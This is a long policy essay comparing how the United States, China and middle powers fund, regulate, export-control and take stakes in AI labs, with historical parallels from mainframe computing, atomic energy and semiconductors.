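The idea had not produced a deal by late August, when *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) still treated the fund as something Trump might create. As of early December, no lab appears to have handed over any shares. The proposal is much stronger evidence of what the president and one chief executive were willing to discuss than of what the government will own.

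The government's stake in Intel makes a stake in OpenAI more believable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026), a podcast episode, counts 30 announced government investments since Trump returned to office, worth $26.7 billion. The most prominent is in Intel, where the government became the largest shareholder without a new appropriation from Congress by using grant money left over from the Biden-era CHIPS Act. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give nine companies, including IBM and GlobalFoundries, about $2 billion for quantum computing in exchange for shares.

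At the average price SoftBank is paying, a five percent stake in OpenAI would cost roughly $25 billion, almost as much as all 30 investments combined. This may be one reason the discussion has been about a donation.

| Stake | Size | What the government gives | Main stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada in Cohere | About 3–4% | Up to C$1.6 billion | Domestic control over AI and data; a share of the profits |
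| Germany in Cohere (planned) | Tiny, with special rights | One euro | Competitiveness, jobs and research |
| United States in Intel | About 10% | Money from existing chip grants | Domestic chipmaking and national security |
| United States in OpenAI (proposed) | 5% | Nothing | A share of AI's profits for the public |

Like Canada's stake in Cohere, the proposed stake in OpenAI would give the government a few percent of a company that private investors continue to own and run. But Canada is paying Cohere and could attach conditions because Cohere wanted the money, whereas OpenAI would be paying the US government. Nothing in the reported plan gives the US government rights over OpenAI's models or spending.

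Germany also expects to get its stake almost for free, but for nearly the opposite purpose. It wants the stake's special rights and has shown no interest in dividends from a one-euro holding, whereas the United States would get potentially valuable shares and, as far as has been reported, no special rights.

Altman says OpenAI would give away a stake worth $25 billion so that Americans get more of the benefit from AI. Sebastian Mallaby, one of the podcast's hosts, mentions more self-interested possible motives, including public goodwill, Trump's friendship and government contracts. Zuckerman suspects that leading labs want protection from regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. If he is right, the stake might reduce the state's control over the labs, because a government that profits from OpenAI's shares has a reason to treat the company leniently.

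Someone who objects that middle powers have no frontier labs would call this resemblance superficial, since companies that can raise private capital do not need the state's money. Rebecca Patterson, Mallaby's co-host, says that OpenAI has plenty of access to capital. Mallaby is less sure, noting that the company is losing money and might or might not list its shares in 2027. If private investors stopped funding it, an American lab could need public money for much the same reason as Cohere. The labs' independence from the Treasury therefore depends on financial markets as well as on their technical lead.

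Canadian and American leaders do share one stated reason. Canada's prime minister wants Canadians to share in Cohere's profits, and Trump wants Americans to share in the profits of the leading labs. This reason doesn't depend on a country being behind in AI, and if anything it should be stronger in the United States, where the profits may eventually be far larger. It gives the mechanism claim some support, but only as a prediction about small shareholdings.

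The order of events makes it unlikely that Washington was following Canada. Trump asked the Treasury and Commerce departments to plan a sovereign wealth fund in 2025, the government bought a stake in Intel that August, and the OpenAI talks became public in June 2026. Canada did not announce its Cohere stake until late October. A forecaster predicting American equity proposals would have learned more from the Intel purchase than from any middle-power AI champion.

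### The argument over public ownership

In June, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, proposed making large AI companies hand over half their shares to the government. According to Zuckerman, Sanders reasons that the companies built their models from the collective work of the world's writers and artists, so the public should share in the wealth. Trump said that on economics he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart". But half the shares, if they carried ordinary votes, could give the government effective control over a lab, while five percent could not.

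A second argument for public control, which Aschenbrenner makes, is security, and some members of Congress seem to think similarly. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets the phrase as an early sign of contingency planning and does not expect a takeover soon.

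Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, opposes every form of nationalization in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), both "hard" (outright government ownership) and "soft", which for him includes equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. (Cheng and Katzke use "soft nationalization" more broadly.) He mainly argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas, firms and business models will work, and that people find out through competition. Officials who co-owned the labs would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to pursue. Thierer thinks broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulation could deal with the real concerns about AI at a lower cost.

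Thierer's argument is strongest against Sanders's plan, because taxation could also give the public a share of AI profits without making the government an investor in the companies it regulates. It is less convincing against a passive five percent stake, which would leave technical decisions to the labs, although even a small stake might tempt officials to protect those labs from new competitors. His alternatives also do not fully answer the security argument. A tax would do nothing about a model that officials thought was dangerous, and a general rule might come too late.

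The dispute with the Pentagon strengthens his warning about political decision-making. Lin found that officials had used a national security law to make an example of a critic. A government that also controlled the company's board would have had quieter ways to get what it wanted, and there might have been no lawsuit. But the government had no stake in the company, so ownership was not the source of the abuse she described.

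### Three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, reviews them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models, and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws. They differ in when the government could step in and how far inside the companies it could reach.

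- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. The government could still block a model it judged dangerous.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The government could keep a product off the market by withholding its approval.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm when their models act against third parties in unintended ways. It would also let the government require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow.

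The power to block a model would give the Fable 5 restriction a firmer legal basis. Officials would no longer have to treat a domestic release as an export, and companies might get the defined process that Anthropic asked for. The European Commission's authority is the nearest middle-power equivalent.

The nine countries have no close equivalent to the stronger powers in Schiff's measure and the SAFE AI Act. None makes a developer get permission before releasing a frontier model, and none can tell a lab to slow the growth of its models' abilities. If Congress passed either measure and the government used it, the United States would have a lasting arrangement not found in the middle-power cases. That would disprove the strong range claim much more clearly than the nineteen days without Fable 5.

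None of the bills would put the government in charge of AGI development in Anderson-Samways and Delaney's strict sense, because officials would not acquire the finished models. Policy has moved more toward the growing control over private labs that Cheng and Katzke forecast than toward a single government project, but in a less orderly way than their account suggests. The Commerce Department withdrew one control after less than three weeks, and a court struck down others.

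Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a strong law, but Trump would still have to sign it. The MONITOR Act would require him to accept the kind of advance approval that his June order avoided. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if that happened in the spring of 2027, they would not begin until the autumn of 2028. Until then, officials alarmed by a new model would probably use the same tools as in 2026.

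## How has China treated its leading AI companies so far?

Since 2023, Chinese officials have required companies to get clearance before opening a chatbot to the Chinese public. This is a more direct power than American officials had in June 2026, when they could take Fable 5 off the market only by treating an ordinary product launch as an export.

China also helps test the objection that middle powers act as they do because they lack frontier AI, since it is partly in the same position. It has several strong labs, but their best models trail the American ones by some months, and US export controls limit the chips they can buy. CSET estimates that the US has 75% of the world's AI computing power and China has 15%. If the objection is right, Beijing should supply its labs with what they lack, as Ottawa does, and also try to control what they already have, as Washington does.

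### Clearance before launch

The Carnegie Endowment (2023) identifies three sets of Chinese rules as the most important: one from 2021 on recommendation algorithms, one from 2022 on synthetic content such as deepfakes, and a 2023 draft on generative AI, the final version of which took effect that August. Before offering a generative model to the Chinese public, a company must assess the model's security, register the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and wait for clearance. Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, after the regulator cleared it.

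These rules are mostly about political content. They don't require permission to train a model, and they don't apply to models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. Still, they weaken the claim that the nine middle-power cases cover everything that could happen, because China has required permission before launch for three years and none of the nine countries does. A regulator that can hold back a chatbot over its politics could presumably also hold one back over its hacking skills.

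The timing also counts against the objection. Beijing set up this system when Chinese labs were much further behind OpenAI than they are now, so it can't have been a response to domestic frontier models. The Communist Party's long-standing control of public speech explains it better.

### State investors in DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, is the best-documented case of state investment. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, financed it through his hedge fund before he brought in outside investors in 2026. He led the first round himself, which secured his control of the company (Jiang 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). In May he repeatedly told investors that he was still pursuing AGI.

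State investors' share of DeepSeek's funding rose from 2% in the first round to 27% in the second, which had raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) by late October. These figures come from 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which summarises details first published in The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. State investors therefore put about $4.3 billion into the second round, more than three times the most that Canada has promised Cohere.

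This jump is unlikely to be the start of a takeover. The 27% is a share of the money raised, not of the company. Most of the named state investors are large commercial businesses, including the telecoms carriers China Mobile and China Telecom and the insurer China Life, and they put in between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan each. The private internet company Tencent put in 10 billion. The national AI fund, which has the clearest policy role, contributed 1 billion yuan, less than 1% of the round and the same sum it invested the first time.

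Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that company records list the two carriers among the investors in a partnership set up for the round. Investors in such partnerships usually leave the voting to a manager. No special rights for state investors in DeepSeek have become public.

DeepSeek doubled the size of its funding round partway through. According to The Information, it raised so much because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive and because it wanted a reserve in case the AI boom turned out to be a bubble. Rising chip prices are a problem for AI companies trying to catch up, and US export controls make it worse. But private investors supplied almost three-quarters of the money, so DeepSeek depended little on the state. Cohere is similar, since Canadian government money may make up between a sixth and a quarter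 of its latest round.

A state can also get more power from a much smaller stake. In April 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is now one of China's largest AI developers. The stake came with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. That director can't outvote the other two, but the seat gives officials early knowledge of the company's plans. The nearest middle-power cases are Yandex's golden share and perhaps Germany's planned one-euro stake in Cohere.

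### The cancelled sale of Manus

The Chinese government has also undone a foreign takeover of an AI company that had already left the country. Manus, which makes an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own), attracted worldwide attention in spring 2025. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore. In December the American company Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

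Several Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, according to 荣's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026). In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase of Manus and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the deal and was independent again.

Britain and France could also block a foreign purchase of an AI company, but the Chinese government's power extended further. It could intervene in Manus's case even after the company had moved its legal home abroad, because the company's technology came from China. American officials might have similar power over a lab that tried to leave the United States.

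Manus's product relied on other companies' models, and Manus is not a frontier lab. Beijing may have cared less about the agent itself than about other Chinese founders following the same route to an American buyer. New State Council rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July. According to 荣, these rules govern where Chinese AI companies can move and who can own them, while the export catalogue defines which technologies count as core national assets.

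### Export controls on 23 AI technologies

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Companies would not be allowed to export the banned ones and would need a licence to export the restricted ones. The ministries asked for public comments by 15 November, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026).

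The proposed bans include AI that generates and alters malicious code. They also cover large models trained on what the state classes as core data, and high-performance agents built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. The restrictions are broader. By 荣's account, the core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model meets any one of these tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations;
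- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it is among the ten most capable in the world.

President Biden's 2023 order used the same computing threshold to decide which developers had to report to the government, and the EU's AI Act uses a threshold one-tenth as high. The third test is more unusual, and it would be almost useless to a government without labs near the frontier, because no domestic model would meet it.

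Three Chinese models exceed the size limit: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is smaller, with 1.6 trillion parameters, but qualifies by its ranking. The proposal would hardly affect the models whose weights are already public, because it exempts technology that has entered the public domain. Baidu could not use that exemption because it has not released ERNIE 5.0's weights.

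Baidu would need a licence to let a foreign bank install ERNIE 5.0 on the bank's own servers, and the commerce ministry could refuse it. Baidu would not need one if the bank's staff used the model through a website or an app. 谢 and 黄's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesman who explained that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The state could therefore also block a sale of the technology to a foreign owner or a takeover that gave a foreign owner control. It would gain no new power over what a lab trains or launches in China.

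The Chinese proposal is almost the reverse of the American order against Fable 5. The Commerce Department stopped foreigners from using a model that remained on Anthropic's systems, while the proposal would allow that kind of use and focus on restricting transfers of the model itself. The reason may be commercial. Chinese labs have won foreign customers with low prices, and on 21 August the internet regulator published a plan to help digital and AI companies compete abroad, as the Trivium China Podcast discussed that month.

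The proposal's effect on open-weight releases is the least certain. The spokesman said that a company publishing restricted AI technology as open source would qualify for an automatic licence, which officials would issue more or less on filing. The burden on companies would be light, but the ministry would learn of releases in advance. If a particular model worried officials, they could try to end automatic licensing, which would let them decide whether Chinese open models are released. The proposal does not announce any plan to do this.

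Since 16 October, an interim rule has required companies to register before exporting any of the listed technologies. On 22 October a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and another lab, MiniMax, had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) calls this state approval, though the interim rule requires only registration. MiniMax's registration covers some models it has not yet released, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). The founder of an AI start-up told the same outlet that smaller companies had previously held back abroad because they had to guess what was allowed.

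### Shortage or control?

| Tool | Documented case | What the state can do | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance before launch | Baidu, August 2023 | Keep a chatbot from the Chinese public | Control |
| Small stake with a board seat | ByteDance, April 2021 | Follow and influence a subsidiary's decisions | Control |
| State investment | DeepSeek, 2026 | Supply or withhold money; no special rights made public | Mostly shortage |
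| Veto over a foreign sale | Manus, April 2026 | Undo a purchase | Control, and keeping talent |
| Export registration | DeepSeek and MiniMax, October 2026 | See transfers in advance; refuse some if the proposal becomes law | Control |

Only one of these tools mainly addresses a shortage, which makes China look more like the United States than like Canada. But the table exaggerates the difference, because an order against a named company leaves a public record, while cheap computing power or a government contract often doesn't. The government guidance funds would be a very large entry on the shortage side if public records connected their money to particular labs.

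With that allowance, the objection fits the evidence reasonably well. Beijing funds things Chinese labs lack, such as chips, and its newest controls cover things they already have. The commerce ministry even plans to take technologies off the export-control list once they are no longer advanced, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The controls would then shift to whichever technologies China leads in. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also link the revision to China's shift from depending on imported technology to also exporting it.

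To fit China, the objection must account for a state that subsidizes and restricts AI at the same time, sometimes with the same company. DeepSeek, for example, took state money and registered its exports in the same month. China does both because, like the United States, it is ahead in some layers of the technology and behind in others. It has very good models but is short of advanced chips. Canada and France are therefore useful guides to how Beijing will handle funding, but not to how it will handle release.

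Imitation could also explain part of the pattern. The ministry says it drew on international practice, and the United States had used export controls on a frontier model four months earlier. If Beijing copied Washington, the two leading powers' actions are less independent as evidence than they seem.

### Steering before seizure

The Cairo Review essay argues that Beijing has little need to nationalize its labs because it can already steer them. Besides registration, it can use data rules and cybersecurity reviews, which leave the owners in place. Seizure would add little to these powers and could do serious damage, since a lab run by officials might lose its best researchers and fall behind. The essay cites policy documents that promise better pay for talent and support for private companies as signs that Beijing knows this. It predicts that the state will build a "strategic exoskeleton"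 of computing platforms, standards and public contracts around the labs.

The essay also lists party channels, procurement and computing power from state-owned companies as tools. It does not connect any of these to a particular lab, so it is hard to know how much they matter.

Beijing might go further, the essay suggests, under any of five conditions:

- a lab becomes strategically indispensable and resists guidance;
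- a model causes a major safety or political incident;
- war or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan;
- American or allied labs cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on private companies whose interests differ from the state's;
- the state loses control of computing power, for example because labs use foreign clusters or foreign capital.

Even then, it expects tighter licensing, mandatory government access and limits on foreign use of models before any formal takeover.

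The fourth condition is the closest to being met. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing. But they also prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions, so on this point the companies and the state want the same thing. On the fifth condition, officials seem fairly relaxed about foreign clusters. Their October proposal would give automatic licences to Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad.

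The essay predicted this kind of step before the proposal was made. This is modest support, because almost any theory of Chinese policy would have predicted more licensing.

The essay also describes a contrary view, held by many American analysts, that China's private labs are already nationalized in all but name. The history of the export proposal is evidence against that view. In July officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Analysts on the Trivium China Podcast said at the time that Beijing was weighing its models' competitiveness against security risks. The October version did not restrict foreign access through apps and websites, and the ministry says it listened to the main companies before publishing it. Ministries often make such claims, but the proposal was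 plainly milder than what officials and the companies had discussed in July.

If informal guidance worked as well as the essay suggests, Manus would probably not have moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. Officials stopped the sale only with a formal order, and new rules on outbound investment and technology exports followed within six months. Officials seem to have strong control once they notice a problem but are less able to prevent one. The case still favours regulation over nationalization, since Beijing blocked the sale without taking any shares in the company.

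According to the essay, there is also no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry. If so, Beijing has not yet had a dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic. The proposed export ban on defence agents suggests that officials expect such systems to matter. A dispute with a lab over their use would test Beijing's ability to steer its labs more than anything has so far, and the public might never hear about it.

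## In earlier technologies, did leading powers act like their followers?

The United States and China are still deciding how to treat their AI labs, so their conduct to date cannot show whether the middle-power cases predict the arrangements they eventually adopt. Computers and atomic energy offer a better test because historians know how they turned out. Someone who knew only how Britain, France and Japan built up their computer industries in the 1960s could have guessed that the US government paid for research and bought from domestic companies, but probably not that it would spend thirteen years in court trying to break up IBM, the most successful of those companies. Someone who knew only the British and French atomic weapons programs would have guessed the American arrangement fairly well.

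### Rivals to IBM in Britain, France and Japan

In the 1960s the American company IBM dominated the market for mainframes, the large computers that businesses, laboratories and governments used. On 21 March 1968 Tony Benn, Britain's Minister of Technology, announced that the country's main commercial computer makers would merge into International Computers Limited (ICL). According to Hansard (1968), the official record of parliamentary debates, the government would contribute £17 million over five years, with £13.5 million for research grants and £3.5 million to buy 10.5% of the shares. The government would have one director on the board, but Benn said it did not intend to interfere in day-to-day management. He told MPs that ICL was one-twentieth the size of IBM.

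Benn explained in the June debate (Hansard, 1968) that ICL would get the full amount of the grants only if it raised its research spending by a minimum amount, and that it had to report regularly to the ministry. He said Britain could not "afford to depend wholly on foreign or foreign-controlled manufacturers", and he worried about the cost of imports. When a Conservative MP asked why ICL could not raise the money on the London stock market, Benn replied that private investors there would not fund the research. Canada's investment in Cohere has much the same form.

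Britain also promised to buy government computers from British firms "whenever reasonably possible", a policy Benn restated in a written answer in Hansard (1968). He had announced £17 million of support, but yearly figures in Hansard (1977) add up to £57 million by the last payment in September 1976. ICL survived for decades with help from large public contracts. The Japanese company Fujitsu bought 80% of it in 1990 and the rest in 2002, according to the Science Museum Group's *Archive of International Computers Ltd*.

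France had a more direct reason to fear dependence. In 1964 the American company General Electric bought about half of Machines Bull, the leading French computer maker. In May 1965 the US government refused to license the export of one of the most powerful American computers to France's atomic energy commission, as Inria's *Séminaire supercalculateurs* (2013) recounts. President Kennedy had already made American assistance depend on France's nuclear policy. In July 1966 French ministers launched the Plan Calcul, a national computing programme, and by the end of the year private electrical groups had combined their computer subsidiaries into a new company, CII. The state supported CII through a contract signed in 1967 but took no shares at first.

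The embargo cannot fully explain the Plan Calcul. Inria notes that the programme aimed at mid-range business computers and had only vague plans for a large machine like the one Washington had refused. By 1969 France had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any country except the United States. It could buy most of what it wanted, so the government was probably at least as worried about losing an industry as about losing access. CII later merged with Honeywell-Bull, and in 1982 the French state took control of the combined company.

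Japan supported several computer manufacturers at once. In 1961 seven of them set up a joint leasing company with encouragement from the Ministry of International Trade and Industry. It bought their computers, partly with loans from a state bank, and rented them to customers, who could otherwise have rented from IBM. The ministry let IBM manufacture in Japan only after IBM agreed to license its patents to Japanese companies. In the early 1970s the ministry grouped six manufacturers into three pairs and subsidized new models to compete with IBM's. The manufacturers stayed in private hands throughout, as do the AI developers that Japan subsidizes today.

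### IBM as contractor and defendant

The American government supported its computer industry earlier and far more heavily than the others did. It provided roughly three-quarters of the computer field's total funding before 1960, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s and about 35% in 1963. The largest project was SAGE, an air-defence system that used computers to track approaching bombers. IBM built 56 machines for it and earned more than $500 million. Britain's £17 million for ICL was worth about $41 million at the 1968 exchange rate, less than a tenth of what IBM earned from SAGE.

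The US government also tried building computers itself. The National Bureau of Standards, a federal agency, finished a computer called SEAC in 1950 after delays to a commercial order. The National Research Council describes it as the first working American electronic computer that stored its own program. But the bureau lost much of its research funding in the mid-1950s, partly because of an unrelated controversy over battery additives. That ended any chance of it becoming the government's centre for computing. Rather than nationalize, the Navy helped its codebreaking engineers set up a private company after the war, Engineering Research Associates, so that it could keep using their skills under contract.

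The U.S. government took IBM to court while it was also paying the company. In January 1956, IBM settled an antitrust case about its business machines by accepting a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. The decree covered how IBM sold and serviced its tabulating machines (*United States v. International Business Machines Corporation*, S.D.N.Y. 1956). On 17 January 1969, in the last days of the Johnson administration, the Justice Department sued again and accused IBM of monopolizing the $3 billion market for general-purpose computers. *U.S. Accuses I.B.M. of Monopolizing Computer Market* (Dale, 1969) reported that the department would seek at least a partial breakup.

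The government alleged that IBM kept its position by giving away software services, selling hardware and software for a single price, and announcing low-profit "fighting machines" mainly to discourage customers from buying from competitors, according to the Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum on the 1969 Case* (1995). The litigation produced more than 104,000 pages of transcript and cost the department $1 million to $2 million a year, according to Levy and Weizer in *System Error*.

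On 8 January 1982 William Baxter, head of the antitrust division, dropped the case. He said IBM had won its very large market share legally and the evidence of unlawful practices since then was "very, very weak". The Department of Justice included those remarks in a filing defending the 1956 order, so it had reason to stress that IBM still had a large share in 1982. The news report *End of Action on I.B.M. Follows Erosion of its Dominant Position* emphasizes more how far the company's lead had shrunk.

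The British and American governments treated their largest computer companies in almost opposite ways. In March 1968 Britain merged its computer manufacturers into ICL and decided not to refer the merger to its Monopolies Commission. Ten months later the United States sued to split up IBM. American antitrust law was older and stronger, which explains part of the contrast, but Britain also had competition law and chose not to use it on a company one-twentieth of IBM's size. The American government could take more risks with its leading firm because the country had several others larger than ICL, including Honeywell and Control Data.

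Anyone using the follower countries to predict American policy would have been right about subsidies and government purchases but wrong about the order, since the United States acted first and the followers were trying to make up for it. Benn told MPs that American manufacturers already had the "enormous advantage" of a home market backed by defence and space spending, and presented ICL partly as a response. The 1956 settlement came a decade before ICL and CII existed, so nobody could have predicted it from those companies.

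In 1965 the United States let IBM and its rivals sell ordinary computers almost anywhere in the West, but it blocked a sale that might have helped France design nuclear weapons. None of the followers did anything similar either. Britain, France and Japan wanted to sell more computers abroad, and none of them made a machine that the United States badly needed. The US order against Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026 used the same kind of legal power over a private company's product as the 1965 refusal.

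### State monopolies over atomic energy

The US Army had run the atomic bomb project since 1942. By 1946 the project had cost nearly $2 billion, about 0.3% of US output in 1943–45. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), took over from the Army in January 1947. The law gave the AEC ownership of all fissionable material in the country and required compensation for private owners. It also gave the AEC nearly all the plants that could produce such material and prohibited private patents on atomic weapons.

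France and Britain also chose state bodies. De Gaulle's provisional government created the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA) by decree on 18 October 1945, as a public body with its own legal personality and budget. Britain first gave the work to a government department, the Ministry of Supply. In 1954 Parliament transferred it to the UK Atomic Energy Authority, a public corporation. Both countries' weapons programmes were entirely under state control when Britain tested its first bomb in 1952 and France tested its first in 1960.

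The American system left more room for private organisations. General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, both under contract. British civil servants did much of the equivalent work. But the US Atomic Energy Commission owned the sites and the material and decided what they were for, so the three countries' arrangements were alike in the respects that matter most for forecasting.

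A Canadian case comes closer to nationalization in the strict sense. In January 1944 the government took over Eldorado, a private company that mined and refined uranium, by compulsorily acquiring its shares. Two years later the United States also took atomic material out of private hands. An observer might have predicted this from the Eldorado takeover, but the two governments' decisions were not independent, because Eldorado was supplying the American bomb project when Canada took it over.

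Timing also weakens the other matches. The US Army had controlled the American project for three years before the CEA was founded, so France did not go first, even though the CEA is older than the AEC. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew how it operated. Britain and France were also nationalizing other energy industries, including electricity, in the late 1940s, so a state body was the normal choice there. Private companies supplied most of the electricity in the United States, so a state monopoly departed much further from custom. The American case is therefore better evidence than the French one that fear of a weapon can override a country's usual way of running industry.

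### Military importance or rank?

The United States led in both computing and atomic energy, so its rank cannot explain why it left computers in private hands but gave the state a monopoly over atomic material. Britain and France trailed in both and made much the same distinction, supporting private computer companies but setting up state bodies for atomic energy. Some difference between the technologies must have mattered more than who was ahead, and military importance is the obvious candidate.

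Governments seem to have taken ownership where the product itself was close to being a weapon, and to have relied on contracts and export licences where it was one input among many. Bomb-grade uranium had almost no civilian use, and an enemy who obtained enough of it had finished the hardest part of making a bomb. Military importance in general cannot explain the difference, because computers were militarily important too. IBM designed its Stretch supercomputer for Los Alamos, and buyers used half the Stretch machines it sold for nuclear weapons research. But computers were also useful to airlines and banks, and an enemy who obtained one still had to design and build a weapon.

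The later history of atomic energy supports this explanation. Once reactors could generate electricity, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which allowed private companies to own reactors if the AEC licensed them. In 1964 Congress let them own the fuel too. The weapons programme remained a state monopoly. Britain and France, by contrast, gave nuclear power stations to state-owned electricity companies. The leader and its followers diverged as soon as part of the technology had an ordinary commercial use, and each country returned to its usual practice.

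Rank still mattered within a single technology, as American chipmaking shows. In the mid-1980s Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips. In 1987 fourteen American manufacturers formed a research consortium, SEMATECH, with a budget of $200 million a year, half of it from the Pentagon. The government spent about $870 million before SEMATECH's board decided to stop taking federal money after 1996, according to the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, a student essay that argues for a similar consortium to develop AGI. The essay credits SEMATECH with restoring American leadership in chips, although a 1986 trade agreement with Japan and the success of American processors probably also helped.

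Japan ran a chip research consortium from 1976 to 1979, while it was catching up with the United States, and Americans knew the program well. The Japanese consortium did predict a later American one, SEMATECH, but the United States formed SEMATECH only after falling behind. The federal stake in Intel in 2025 fits the same pattern.

| Technology | What followers did | What the United States did | Would an observer of the followers have predicted it? |
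|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes: funding | Grants, loans and preference for domestic machines | Much larger defence contracts | Yes, but American support came first |
| Mainframes: companies | Mergers; a 10.5% state stake in ICL | No stake in IBM; two antitrust cases | No |
| Mainframes: exports | Encouraged sales abroad | Refused France a licence in 1965 | No |
| Atomic weapons | State bodies | State monopoly, with contractors running many sites | Yes, though the US Army was in charge by 1942 |
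| Nuclear power after 1954 | State-owned electricity companies | Private reactors under licence | No |
| Memory chips in the 1980s | Japanese research consortium, 1976–79 | SEMATECH | Yes, once the United States was behind |

The table gives little support to the frequency claim, that arrangements common among middle powers are more likely in leading ones. Two of the claim's three correct predictions concern support for an industry, and the third concerns a weapon. The mechanism claim has better support, because governments at every rank took control of atomic weapons for broadly the same reason, which did not depend on copying one another. For AI, the comparison suggests watching whether officials treat a model as a general business tool, like IBM's computers, or as something close to a weapon in itself.

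The table covers only a few technologies, and most of its rows come from the early Cold War. Choosing others, such as jet engines or satellites, might give a different result.

### How often Washington has taken control

A longer list of technologies can at least show how often the US government has controlled them. An exploratory study posted on a public online forum tried to calculate this frequency as a starting point for forecasts about AGI. It defined control as roughly the government's ability to make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying a technology. Joint projects with companies or allies count if the government holds at least half of the decision-making power. The definition excludes the regulatory powers that the US government had over AI at the time of writing.

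The author used Bill Anderson-Samways's unpublished list of 27.5 innovations, dated from 1886 to 2023. It includes general-purpose technologies, ambitious scientific projects and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Some entries count as partly government-controlled. The electronic computer, for example, scores one-third because several groups developed it under different arrangements. The automobile and the laser score zero, and the first synthetic virus scores one.

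| Group of innovations | Number | Under US government control | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| World wars and Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| Peacetime | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| Costly projects | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Other projects | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

The study counts a project as costly if the share of the economy spent on it would equal more than a billion dollars in today's American economy. It found no clear decline in government control over time. Its author warns that the sample is small and that the wartime comparison mostly compares 1914–1991 with all other years, so something besides war could explain the difference.

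The gaps between the groups depend on very few cases. If the author had judged one of the three government-controlled costly projects differently, the rate for costly projects would have fallen to 25%, almost the same as for the others. Judging two of the wartime cases differently would have lowered the wartime rate to about 22%. The results point in the direction the atomic case suggests, but they could easily be due to chance.

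In the comments, a reader of the study objected to its coding. The aeroplane scores zero for government control, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all worked for the government during the Second World War. The decoding of the human genome also scores zero, although the government initiated, directed and paid for much of the project. The reader also thought the list arbitrary, since "nanotechnology" is a whole field while another entry is a single technique for changing which hosts a virus can infect. The list includes the standard model of particle physics but leaves out quantum mechanics and relativity.

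The author replied that the scores were approximations but should be reasonable on average. Most came from Anderson-Samways, who gave his reasons for each one. For the aeroplane, he looked at the Wright brothers, who had no government affiliation when they invented it. The author partly shared the concern about the choice of innovations and blamed a lack of time for many omissions.

The reader still objected that, by the same reasoning, AI could never come under government control, because a few academics had invented neural networks with little government involvement. (The Navy did fund Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, but it did not direct his work in detail.) The author answered that nobody knows whether the decisive step towards AGI will be a scientific breakthrough, a huge increase in scale or a new combination of existing methods, so a mixture of stages was a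 reasonable basis for comparison. A better study would score government control at each stage and weight the stages by importance.

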